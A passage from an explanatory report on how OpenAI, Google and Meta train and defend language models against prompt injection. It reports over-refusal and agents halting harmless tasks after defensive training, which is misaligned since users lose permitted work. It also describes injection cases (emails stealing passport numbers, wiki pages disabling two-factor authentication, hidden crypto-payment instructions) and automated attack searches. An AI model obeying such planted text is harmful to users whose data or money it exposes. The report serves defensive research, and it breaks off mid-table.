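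The training caused some over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests. The trained model did worse than the comparison model on two tests, one of innocent questions about the system message and the other of permitted requests that looked like jailbreaks. The researchers had designed both tests to expose over-refusal, and they expected no noticeable effect in ordinary use.

These tests used fixed attacks, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would handle an attacker who adapts to the training. Wallace and colleagues thought their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks.

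### The chain of command in the Model Spec

OpenAI has since made the ranking part of its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025) calls the ranking a "chain of command" and gives it six levels. It calls deployers that build on OpenAI's models "developers".

| Level | Source of the instruction |
|---|---|
| Root | Rules in the Model Spec that nobody can override |
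| System | OpenAI, through the Spec or a system message |
| Developer | The deployer, or defaults in the Spec that a deployer can change |
| User | The person using the product, or defaults in the Spec that a user can change |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec that give way to context alone |
| No authority | Tool results, the model's own messages, quoted text, file attachments and images |

The Spec treats the last level differently from the 2024 paper. In the paper, text from a tool had the lowest rank, but in principle the model should follow instructions in it that were aligned with higher-ranked ones. Under the Spec, such text has no authority by default, and the model must treat any instruction in it as information. In one of OpenAI's examples, a web page contains an instruction for visiting models to add a certain link to their answers. The model could add the link and still answer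 the user, but the correct response leaves it out because the link may lead somewhere malicious.

Someone with authority can delegate some of it to a document. In another example, a shop quotes a customer's preferences in its system prompt and tells the model to apply them only to its style. The customer wants the model to end with a certain phrase and grant any shipping discount he requests. In the correct reply, the model uses the phrase but refuses free shipping.

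These rules depend on the model knowing which text is quoted. OpenAI advises deployers to mark untrusted data, and warns that unmarked data can be extremely difficult for a model to distinguish from the deployer's own instructions. Users often paste text without quotation marks, so the Spec also tells the model to infer where the pasted part begins and ends. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a summary of a pasted article on productivity, and the article's last line is an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers. The model should write the summary, point out the odd instruction, and not act on it unless the user confirms it.

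The Spec describes behaviour that OpenAI is aiming for. The company wrote in the 2025 version that its production models did not yet fully reflect it.

### What changed in October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, states that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The chain of command is now in the section on faithfulness to human intent, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

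The new structure appears to give untrusted text the same authority as before. Using a comparison of the old and new versions, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". He was describing the whole hierarchy, not the specific rule on quoted text and tool results, but giving untrusted text more authority would have been a fundamental change.

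Other revisions do affect agents. The Spec now lists manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk, whereas the 2025 version grouped a model misled by a website with one that misunderstood its task. OpenAI also moved the rule on controlling side effects, which favours actions that are easy to reverse, from root level to user level, so a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted the move, though it may make little practical difference given what users could already allow.

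Newsroom America reported that a new subsection explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what a person wants. Treating stored notes as evidence of the user's wishes helps when the notes are genuine, but the false invoice preference that Yang and colleagues described would cause harm by passing as a genuine one.

### IH-Challenge

In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of training tasks for the hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) explains why earlier training had been difficult. A model may fail a task because the task is hard, not because it ranked the instructions wrongly. Conflicts between instructions can be so subtle that a model acting as judge grades responses wrongly, and the model in training can learn to exploit those errors. Models also learn shortcuts, such as refusing whenever a password comes up.

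The paper uses four levels: system, developer, user and tool. It defines the ranking with sets of responses. Let B₀ be every possible response, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, counting down from the system message. Then:

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, the responses in both sets, if there are any;
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if there are none.

If the system message says never to reveal a PIN and the user asks for a reply in Spanish, the model can follow both instructions, so it should answer in Spanish without the PIN. If a tool result then contains an instruction to reveal the PIN, the model should ignore it, because following it would violate the system message.

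Taken literally, this definition would not stop the email attack, because an agent can both summarise the inbox and forward it to a stranger. Unless a higher-level instruction forbids forwarding, one response can satisfy both instructions. The 2024 paper avoids this problem by counting unrelated instructions as misaligned, and the Model Spec does so by giving tool results no authority. A model trained on IH-Challenge has to learn that part of the policy from other training, or generalise to it.

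#### The tasks and the attacker

Each task has a high-priority instruction, an empty slot for a lower-priority message, and a short program that checks the response. The instructions are easy to follow. For example, the model may have to produce valid JSON (a data format), include a certain word or keep a PIN secret. Some tasks combine two to six of these rules. Others require the model to find a pattern in a message and report it in a strict format. A final group contains harmless requests that look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses them.

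During training, a second model without safety guardrails fills the empty slot. It proposes a message, tests it against the model in training, and revises it using the program's result until it stops or runs out of tries. The model in training then answers the final message several times, and reinforcement learning favours the answers that pass. The attacker doesn't learn, but its attacks become harder to resist because it tests them on a model that keeps improving.

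#### What the training achieved

Guo and colleagues applied this to GPT-5-Mini, a small model. The table compares it before and after training.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness on 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a published security test | 88% | 91% |
| Conflicts between system and developer messages | 86% | 86% |
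| Tasks on which adaptive human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 71% | 66% |

OpenAI's internal test is a fixed set of attacks, including attempts to make an agent send malicious emails, so the perfect score on it overstates how well the model resists prompt injection. On CyberSecEval 2, which OpenAI did not write, the failure rate fell only from 12% to 9%.

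The tests with human attackers provide stronger evidence, because the attackers could revise their attacks. OpenAI hired 127 remote workers and usually offered $510 for each combination of model and task type, to be shared among those who broke it. Workers made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained model, compared with 33 against the original, and still succeeded less often. With a second copy of the model checking each response, their success rate fell further, to 7.1% of tasks. But the tasks were the simple ones in IH-Challenge, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent with access to a mailbox would resist attacks.

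Guo and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a model to attack the finished one. The attacker's success rate started low and climbed as it learned. The second model, which checked responses, slowed that climb, even though such additions had done little to help the trained model against fixed attacks and had sometimes made it worse.

When the researchers trained a model without the tasks that penalise refusal, its average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but its score for avoiding unnecessary refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. A developer that reported only robustness could have presented the less useful model as an improvement.

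### Injection results for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

Guo and colleagues ended by asking what would happen if attacker and defender trained at the same time. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced an automated attacker trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already did so well on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests could no longer show much improvement.

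OpenAI has also begun to report its results in more detail. The system card for GPT-5.2 gave scores on injection benchmarks, but VentureBeat noted that it did not break out attack success rates by type of agent. In an August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI reported direct and indirect attacks separately. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three models in that release, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks generated by GPT-Red, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

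On 7 October 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Indirect attacks therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, about a quarter less often than against GPT-5.6 Sol if the two sets of tests are comparable.

The indirect figure matters more for agents. If every attempt had the same independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and an average can combine scenarios that almost never fail with others that fail often. The figures also come from OpenAI's own test environments, and TechRepublic pointed out that the percentages for GPT-5.6 do not give the probability of a breach in a deployed product.

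In September, OpenAI added a similar caution about its alignment tests to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), writing that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### How reliably models follow the ranking

Independent tests have been less favourable than OpenAI's own. McCauley, Kan and Martin published IH-Benchmark in July 2026 to test whether models follow the instruction hierarchy. Vaughan (2026), in *IH-Benchmark and the Instruction Hierarchy Gap*, wrote that the benchmark exposed a gap between the theory and what models do, and warned users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that it obeys rogue tool results more than they think.

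The gap has several possible causes. One is the confusion over sources that Ye and colleagues found, in which a model can learn the ranking and still assign a passage to the wrong level. Training may also cover too little. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that no published method trains models on more than three or four levels, or penalises a serious violation more than a slight one. IH-Challenge fits that description. Its checking programs only pass or fail a response, so using a banned word counts as much as revealing a PIN.

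Better training also makes correct labels more important. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) argues that a model trained on the hierarchy gives more weight to anything labelled as privileged. If a deployer's harness wrongly gives a stranger's text that label, the training helps the attacker. OpenAI can't prevent that mistake in software it doesn't write.

OpenAI responds to unreliable models partly by training them further and partly by limiting what a manipulated agent can do. In *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, OpenAI describes looking for combinations of a source, through which an attacker can influence the system, and a sink, an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the email attack, the source is the stranger's message and the sink is the ability to send mail. ChatGPT's defences aim to control these combinations, for instance by checking links before the agent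 opens them.

The gains in OpenAI's tests with human attackers are large enough to matter, but the ranking will still sometimes fail, so it shouldn't be the only safeguard when an agent is given a dangerous permission.

### When the user asks the agent to follow a document

Ranking instructions by source also helps little when the user wants the agent to follow a document. Programmers expect a coding agent to follow the instructions in a project's README file, and an employee may ask an agent to carry out the steps on a company web page. In these cases the document's only authority comes from the user, and the agent must work out how far that authority extends.

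Under the 2025 Model Spec, the model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task and follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk. If an instruction may be intended but could have serious side effects, the model should ask. Otherwise it should make its best guess and state what it assumed. It should also consider where the text came from. An instruction file in the project's own directory deserves more trust than a stray file among the user's downloads, and a random web page deserves none.

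OpenAI illustrates this with a user who asks the agent to follow new security procedures on their company's internal wiki. An attacker has altered the page to include instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The agent should notice that these steps contradict normal security practice and ask the user before changing anything.

The example shows the right behaviour, but the case is easy because the planted steps are plainly bad. If a planted step resembled ordinary security policy, the model would have far fewer signs that something was wrong. Mowshowitz made a similar criticism of many of the new examples in the October 2026 version, writing that their answers are overdetermined and teach little about difficult cases.

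IH-Challenge doesn't fill this gap either. Its tasks had to be ones a program could grade, so it leaves out ambiguous cases, and the correct response depends only on the high-priority instruction. Such a program couldn't determine whether a user would have wanted the agent to follow the fourth step on a wiki page.

The remaining protection is the Spec's advice to ask the user whenever a mistake would have serious consequences. This works only if users read the question and can recognise a bad instruction, so the Spec also warns against asking about trivial actions.

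## Google: training Gemini on simulated attacks

Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, started from one theft scenario and built software that attempts it repeatedly, whereas OpenAI's training starts from a general rule about whose instructions count. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how the laboratory continuously runs a set of adaptive attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini, and uses what it learns to make the model more resistant.

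### The simulated theft

The test uses a hypothetical agent that can read and send email for its user. Its context contains an invented conversation in which the user mentioned private information, such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, and the agent retrieves a message that the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the private information to the attacker.

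This is close to the Frontier Model Forum's example of an email attack, except that the secret, a passport number, is in the conversation rather than the inbox. Narrowing the agent's access to old mail would therefore not protect the number, but a rule limiting whom the agent may write to still would.

The attacker controls the email but has never seen the conversation. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, an earlier account of the same framework, says that researchers measure each injection's success rate on a diverse set of conversations. An injection scores well only if it extracts whatever private information a conversation contains. Google considers this harder than getting a model to misbehave in a general way.

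In other respects, the simulated attacker has more help than a real one would. The attacks include three families of automated search, called actor-critic, beam search, and tree of attacks with pruning. Each tries an injection, looks at the model's response, and revises the injection. The first two also receive a probability score that indicates how close an attempt came to working, which someone attacking a finished product would not normally see. Google deliberately made the attacks as strong as it could, because weak attacks are a poor test of how vulnerable a model is. The resulting attack success rates are for a determined attacker with unusual access, so they don't predict what share of malicious emails would succeed in practice.

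### Rerunning the attacks against each defence

An automated search produces an injection suited to the system it targets. After adding a defence, researchers can reuse the old injection as a fixed attack or rerun the search against the defended system.

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that several simple defences greatly reduced the success of fixed attacks but did much worse against adaptive ones. The defences included Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, and self-reflection, in which the model reviews its own behaviour for signs of an attack. Both stay the same while the attacker searches for an attack that works, so every failed attempt gives the attacker information about what to change.

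Google DeepMind concluded that developers who test a defence only against fixed attacks will overestimate its security. Nasr and colleagues reached the same conclusion later in 2025 from a wider range of published defences. Developers therefore need to search for new attacks each time they change the model or its defences, because the old injections were designed for the previous version. A deployer who sees a low attack success rate should find out whether the attacks were developed against the defended system or an earlier, undefended one.

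### The training loop

Google DeepMind also used the attacks as training material, in a process it calls model hardening. This is a form of adversarial training, and it works in a loop:

1. The automated attacker generates injections that succeed against Gemini in realistic scenarios involving private information.
2. The developers pair each attacked scenario with the response that Gemini should have given, which is to carry out the user's original request and ignore the planted instruction.
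3. They fine-tune Gemini on these pairs, meaning that they train the existing model further so that it becomes more likely to give the desired responses.
4. They run the attacks again on the new model. Any injection that still works shows where it remains weak and can go into the next round of training.

In the passport example, the desired response is an ordinary summary of the email. Otherwise, a model could learn to resist attacks by refusing to handle any message that looked odd, which would make it a poor assistant. Guo and colleagues measured the same risk at OpenAI.

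The fourth step distinguishes this method from training on a list of known attacks. A model can learn to recognise the listed attacks without getting better at resisting new ones, and only a fresh search for attacks will show whether this has happened.

Like OpenAI's web-search training, this method gives the model little practice at deciding how far to follow a document that its user wants it to follow. The planted instructions in Google's examples are malicious, so ignoring them is always correct.

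### How much the training helped

*Lessons from Defending Gemini* reports that adversarial training reduced the attack success rate by 47%. This is an average fall of 47 percentage points, which is a bigger improvement than a relative fall of 47%. A rate that started at 80% would fall to 33%, rather than to about 42%. Since a rate can't fall below zero, the average before training was at least 47%, which means the unhardened model gave up private information in roughly half or more of the attacked scenarios.

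This is strong evidence that training can change how a model handles hostile text, because the attackers were capable. It is weaker evidence about attacks with other aims, because the test measures theft of private data. A model that has learned to keep a passport number private may still obey an instruction to delete a calendar entry or recommend a bad supplier.

Google DeepMind reported that the hardening did not significantly affect Gemini's performance on normal tasks. It also warned that no model is completely immune and that determined attackers might still find new weaknesses. It says it aims to make attacks harder, costlier and more complex. This is sensible when attackers have limited time, though an automated search lets them make more attempts with little extra effort.

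### The layers around the model

Google combines training with other defences in its own products. In June 2025, it described a set of defences for the Gemini app and for Gemini in Workspace, its office suite, which includes Gmail and Docs (Google, 2025). Several of them might stop the passport theft.

The first is a set of classifiers that look for malicious instructions in emails and files and can remove those they recognise before Gemini uses them. Any they miss enter the context, along with what Google calls "security thought reinforcement", which is extra text around the content reminding the model to do the user's task and ignore commands from elsewhere. The hardened model then has to act on that reminder. All three defences depend on a model's judgement, and wording that gets past one may get past the others too.

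The next layer filters Gemini's answers. These can contain links and images, and a web address can carry private data to whoever runs the site. Images are especially risky because an application may load them without the user clicking on anything. Google therefore does not display images from outside addresses, and says that EchoLeak, a known data leak of this kind, does not apply to Gemini as a result. It also checks links with Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous websites, and removes suspicious ones.

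This filter would not help in the passport example, where the data leaves in an ordinary email. The last barrier there is user confirmation, which Google requires for certain risky actions. A user who asked for a summary has a good chance of noticing something is wrong when asked to approve an email to a stranger. They are less likely to notice if they asked the agent to answer twenty messages and one of them is the attacker's.

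Google also warns users about prompt injection. *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* compares it to malware and phishing, and explains that users may unintentionally bring malicious content into a conversation after someone shares it with them. This advice helps people understand warnings, but it can't help them spot text that is invisible on the page.

### Keeping the layers up to date

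Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on", so Google has to keep rebuilding its defences. His team, which works on generative AI security at Google, collects new attacks from human testers, automated attack software, outside researchers paid to report vulnerabilities, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it is new, and enter it in a central catalogue with an owner responsible for fixing it. A tool called Simula then generates variants, which Google uses to train and test its defences.

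Google can update its deterministic controls faster than its model-based defences. For the latter, it has to retrain classifiers and further harden Gemini with new data, and rewrite and test the instructions given to models that act as guards. The deterministic controls are managed in a central policy engine, which holds the rules for user confirmation, links and "tool chaining" (which tool calls an agent may combine). Staff can block a newly discovered attack by editing a configuration, sometimes with a simple text-matching rule, while the slower work on the models continues.

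Of these, rules on tool chaining might help most against the passport theft. For example, a policy could prevent an agent from sending mail to a new address straight after reading a message from a stranger, however persuasive the message was. OpenAI's approach of looking for dangerous pairs of sources and sinks is based on the same idea. Text-matching rules are much weaker because an attacker can reword the text.

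Google tests changes to its defences by simulating attacks on Workspace applications such as Gmail and Docs with the defence on and then off. Because this tests the whole product, the results are more relevant to customers than those from testing the model alone. Gavish writes that hardening has reduced the success rate of attacks without making Gemini less efficient at routine work, but he publishes no figures for either.

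His description also leaves unclear how demanding the simulations are. They use variants generated from attacks already in the catalogue. Google keeps some variants out of the training data to test whether a classifier has learned more than the exact examples it saw. But an unseen variant of a known attack is easier to anticipate than an attack designed around the new defence, and Google DeepMind's own experiments showed how much that difference can matter. Google has automated attackers that revise their attempts, so it could test against both kinds of attack. Without published results, customers can't tell how the defences did against attacks designed around them.

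### What Google has published about Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google's reports on newer models have given less information about how often attacks succeed than its 2025 research did. According to VentureBeat, the Gemini 3 model card lists prompt injection among the risks that Google has mitigated but gives no attack success rate. A deployer comparing suppliers therefore can't tell from the card how often attacks still work.

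Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, is far longer. Its chapters on severe risks cover the four risks that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must always assess, including chemical and biological weapons and loss of control. The section on adversarial robustness, in a chapter on misuse, evaluates jailbreaks that could help people carry out cyberattacks or cause chemical or biological harm.

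Those jailbreak results don't show how well a model resists prompt injection. A model could reliably refuse to explain how to make a weapon and still forward a passport number because of an instruction in an email.

Google released another model in the family, Gemini 4 Carbon, to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). At least one outside company, PromptArmor, has tested it for prompt injection. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark places attacks in long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and checks whether the attacker achieves a serious result such as data theft or ransomware. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon.

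If that is right, the claim partly reflects well on Google, because attacks in the other known benchmarks failed, but it also shows that the model is not immune. PromptArmor sells AI risk assessment services, so it benefits when its own test finds weaknesses that others miss. If every attack in a benchmark fails, that may only show that the attacks are out of date.

### Malicious instructions on the public web

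Laboratory tests measure how often an attack works but not how often anyone tries one. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) reports a search for real attempts on the public web. The search used Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each, mostly from static websites in English.

The search began with software that picked out pages containing phrases typical of known injections. Gemini then judged the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results. The later stages were necessary because most of the initial matches were harmless passages from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. Any classifier that guards an agent has the same problem. If it removed every page containing an attack, a security researcher couldn't get a summary of an article about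 prompt injection.

Most of what remained fell into these groups:

| Type | What the text was meant to make an AI system do |
|---|---|
| Prank | Change its tone, or something equally harmless |
| Guidance | Add relevant context when summarising the page |
| Promotion | Recommend one business over its competitors |
| Deterrence | Stay away from the site, or waste time on a page that never finishes loading |
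| Data theft | Send out private information |
| Destruction | Delete the files on the user's machine |

Google considers only the last two malicious. It found few attempts at data theft, and those were unsophisticated. One was clearly a website owner's experiment. Google thought the destructive example it examined was unlikely to work. Attackers did not appear to be making large-scale use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

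The promotional texts are more concerning than their label suggests. If a user asks an agent to find a good plumber and it recommends one because he hid an instruction on his website, the user has received worse advice without knowing it. Li and colleagues' example of an agent choosing the wrong vendor involves the same kind of harm.

Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It took this as a sign of growing interest among attackers. Google published no counts, so the increase could be from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Three months is also a short period for identifying a trend.

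The finding that attacks were crude also needs some caution, because a search for known phrases is best at finding copies of known attacks. It would probably miss an injection generated by the kind of automated search that Google DeepMind uses, since such an injection need not resemble any known attack. Google acknowledges that its method can miss uncommon attacks. The archive also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and it contains no private email, the route that Google DeepMind's own test simulates.

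Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. Agents are more valuable targets as they become more capable, and attackers can use their own agents to reduce the cost of an attack. In July 2026, Mascellino reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Testing whether an agent leaks information, such as the user's passport number, would not show whether it would make such a payment. Requiring users to confirm each payment would give them a chance to stop it.

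## Meta: an open-weight model trained to ignore injected instructions

Meta SecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama model that researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley trained to resist prompt injection. They released it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter. OpenAI and Google publish results from their training, but outsiders can't examine their models. The method builds on two earlier systems, StruQ and SecAlign, and Sizhe Chen of Berkeley was the first author of all three papers.

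### A separate slot for untrusted data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) takes its idea from parameterised queries, the remedy for SQL injection. It gives the model one slot for the prompt and another for the data.

Ordinary software assembles the input. It separates the slots with tokens reserved for that purpose and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data, so someone who controls a web page can't forge a separator and pass off their own text as the prompt.

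The researchers then trained a model to obey instructions only in the prompt slot. They took a standard set of examples, each with an instruction, a good answer and, in many cases, some data. They left half of the examples unchanged to keep the model useful. In the other half, whenever an example included data, they added an instruction from another example to the data and kept the original answer as the correct one. The added instructions were harmless because the model had to learn to ignore any instruction in the data, not only malicious ones.

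StruQ offers a weaker assurance than a parameterised query, because software enforces the boundary between the slots but the model follows it only through training. Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on two models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama and Mistral, by trying to make them print a chosen phrase. The best handwritten attack had succeeded 96% of the time. With StruQ, handwritten attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time, and the models lost little or no usefulness.

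Automated attacks did much better. The strongest, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses a model's parameters to calculate which changes to a text would make an attack more likely to work. It succeeded on 97% of the test examples against the undefended Llama model and on 58% with StruQ.

### Adding a rejected answer

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) attributes this weakness to StruQ's training, which makes the right answer more likely but never shows the model the wrong one. A language model with a vocabulary of V tokens can give V^L different answers of length L, so making one of them more likely may hardly affect the probability of the particular answer that an attacker wants. The omission would matter little in an image classifier with a few categories, where raising the probability of one category lowers the others.

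SecAlign therefore trains on examples with three parts: an input containing an injection, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. In one example, the user asks for a Python function that does the task described in the data, checking whether a number is prime. The data also contains an injected question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is that dinosaurs are extinct. Software can build such examples without human raters because it takes the injected question from another example and uses that example's correct answer as the rejected one.

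The training uses direct preference optimisation, an existing method for fitting models to human preferences. It adjusts the model to reduce this loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the input, including the injection;
- y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one;
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to input x, where θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts;
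- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this training;
- β is a constant, set to 0.1, that scales the changes in probability;
- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1;
- log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the original model gives the preferred answer with probability 0.2 and the rejected answer with probability 0.4. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. The loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5, or about 0.693.

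Suppose training raises the probability of the preferred answer to 0.4 and lowers that of the rejected one to 0.04. The ratios become 2 and 0.1, with logarithms of 0.693 and −2.303. The expression inside σ is 0.1 × 0.693 − 0.1 × (−2.303), or about 0.300. Since σ(0.300) is about 0.574, the loss falls to about 0.555.

The loss would fall by the same amount if the preferred answer stayed at 0.2 and the rejected one dropped to 0.02. Training can therefore reduce the loss just by making the attacker's answer less likely. This is close to what happened in the experiments on Llama. StruQ lowered the average log probability of the rejected answer to about −140, while SecAlign lowered it to about −300 without affecting the preferred answer. The frozen copy discourages the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. Simpler losses without it tend to produce incoherent text.

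On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the best automated attack succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. On a Mistral model, the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%. The training examples included none of these automated attacks. Chen and colleagues took the results as a hint that secure language models might be possible.

### Making the method work for agents

SecAlign did much worse on a larger model acting as an agent. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and tested the result on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. When there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. No attack succeeded, but attackers have little opportunity to exploit an agent that does almost nothing.

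The researchers found that the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, because SecAlign always put the injected instruction at the end of the data. In an agent's context, the last instruction may be the user's own request. When asked to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, one defended model returned an empty answer. Putting about half of the injections at the start of the data largely fixed this. In a comparison that changed only the injections' position, task completion rose from 15.5% to 84.5%.

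The second change was to train the model on its own answers, generated before this training began. SecAlign had used answers written by an old OpenAI model, so training also pushed the model towards the OpenAI model's style. In Meta SecAlign, the model's answer to the clean task is the preferred one, and its answer to the injected instruction alone is the rejected one. Training on answers from GPT-5, a far more capable model, made the defence weaker. Attacks on InjecAgent, a benchmark of simulated tool calls, then succeeded in 28.5% of cases, compared with 0.5% when the model learned from its own answers.

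The finished method adds an input slot for outside content alongside the usual ones for the system prompt and the user. Training used 19,157 examples, none of them from agent tasks. The 70B model took seven hours to train on eight graphics processors, which is little computing for a company that trains models of this size.

### How it compared with closed models

Chen and colleagues released versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. A 2026 revision of their paper compares the larger version with closed models, which outsiders can use only through their developers' services.

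| Measure | Llama 3.3 70B, undefended | SecAlign | Meta SecAlign | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% | 80.4% | 92.8% |
| AgentDojo: attacked scenarios in which the attack succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| InjecAgent: attacked cases in which the attack succeeded | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| WASP, a web browsing test: attacks carried through to the end | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
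| SEP, a text-only test: samples on which at least one of six attacks succeeded | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% | 52.6% | 74.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, expert science questions: correct answers | 50.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% | 85.1% | 91.0% |

Meta SecAlign resisted the fixed attacks on agents about as well as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, although those two models are far better at science. It did much better than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were in use when the method first appeared in July 2025. Attacks in AgentDojo succeeded in 20.4% of scenarios against GPT-4o and 27.9% against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

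The comparison with closed models is rough, because their services may include hidden defences besides the model. The browsing result comes from 84 attacked samples, so the true rate could be as high as 4.3%. The closed models do poorly on SEP, but that test checks whether a model answers an extra instruction in a text, and answering it may do no harm.

The defence only slightly reduced the 70B model's ordinary ability. The largest drop across eight benchmarks was 2.7 percentage points, in web browsing. The large gain on AgentDojo seems specific to Llama 3.3, which often failed to make a tool call or repeated the same calls. The same training lowered task completion by one to two points on three other models, including Llama 4 Scout.

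A model that ignores instructions in its data could become bad at handling text that contains them. Chen and colleagues tested this by asking models to concisely rewrite 804 sentences that were commands. The undefended model rewrote 19.8% of them correctly, while Meta SecAlign rewrote 78.9% correctly.

### What adaptive attacks did to it

Nasr and colleagues found that fixed attacks on Meta SecAlign in AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found in their own earlier tests that the GCG attack still succeeded on 47.1% of samples against the 70B version and 20.7% against the 8B version, down from 98.1% and 87.0% without the defence. They write that prompt injection "is not solved".

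Meta SecAlign therefore offers little protection from a skilled attacker willing to use a lot of computing power. It should still stop many people who copy known attacks, and most of the malicious text Google found on the public web was of that unsophisticated kind.

### RAISED: keeping the model's normal behaviour

In October 2026, a group mostly at École Polytechnique in France, with one co-author at Google DeepMind, described a side effect of this kind of training: defended agents sometimes stopped partway through harmless tasks (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026, *RAISED*). In their example, a user asks an agent to change a password and to finish the job without further help. The undefended agent finds the verification code with its tools and completes the change, while the defended agent stops and asks the user for the code.

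Dhouib and colleagues suggest that the training had taught the agent to distrust all guidance in tool results. The training constantly penalises the model for following injected instructions in those results, but gives it little practice at following legitimate ones. OpenAI's and Google's published training examples offer similarly little practice at following legitimate instructions in tool results.

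RAISED uses two copies of the model. One stays frozen and generates small simulated tasks with working tools and a program that checks whether the task was completed. Many tasks require the agent to act on something in a tool result, such as a next step or a way to recover from an error. The frozen copy solves the tasks, then separately writes injections and places them in some of the tool results.

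The second copy learns to behave as the first did when there was no attack, a technique called self-distillation. Its training minimises this sum over every token i that the frozen copy produced:

Σᵢ D_KL( qᵢ ‖ p_θ(· | h′ᵢ) )

Here qᵢ is the frozen copy's next-token probabilities after reading the clean text, and p_θ(· | h′ᵢ) is the second copy's after reading h′ᵢ, which is either the same text or a version with injections. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. SecAlign's loss compares two whole answers, while this one also specifies how likely each possible next token should be, which leaves less room for unrelated changes in behaviour.

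The table gives results for Gemma 4 12B, an open-weight model from Google. Dhouib and colleagues call the Meta SecAlign method SecAlign++. AgentDyn is a benchmark in which outside content can include instructions that the agent needs to follow.

| Measure | No defence | SecAlign++ | RAISED |
|---|---|---|---|
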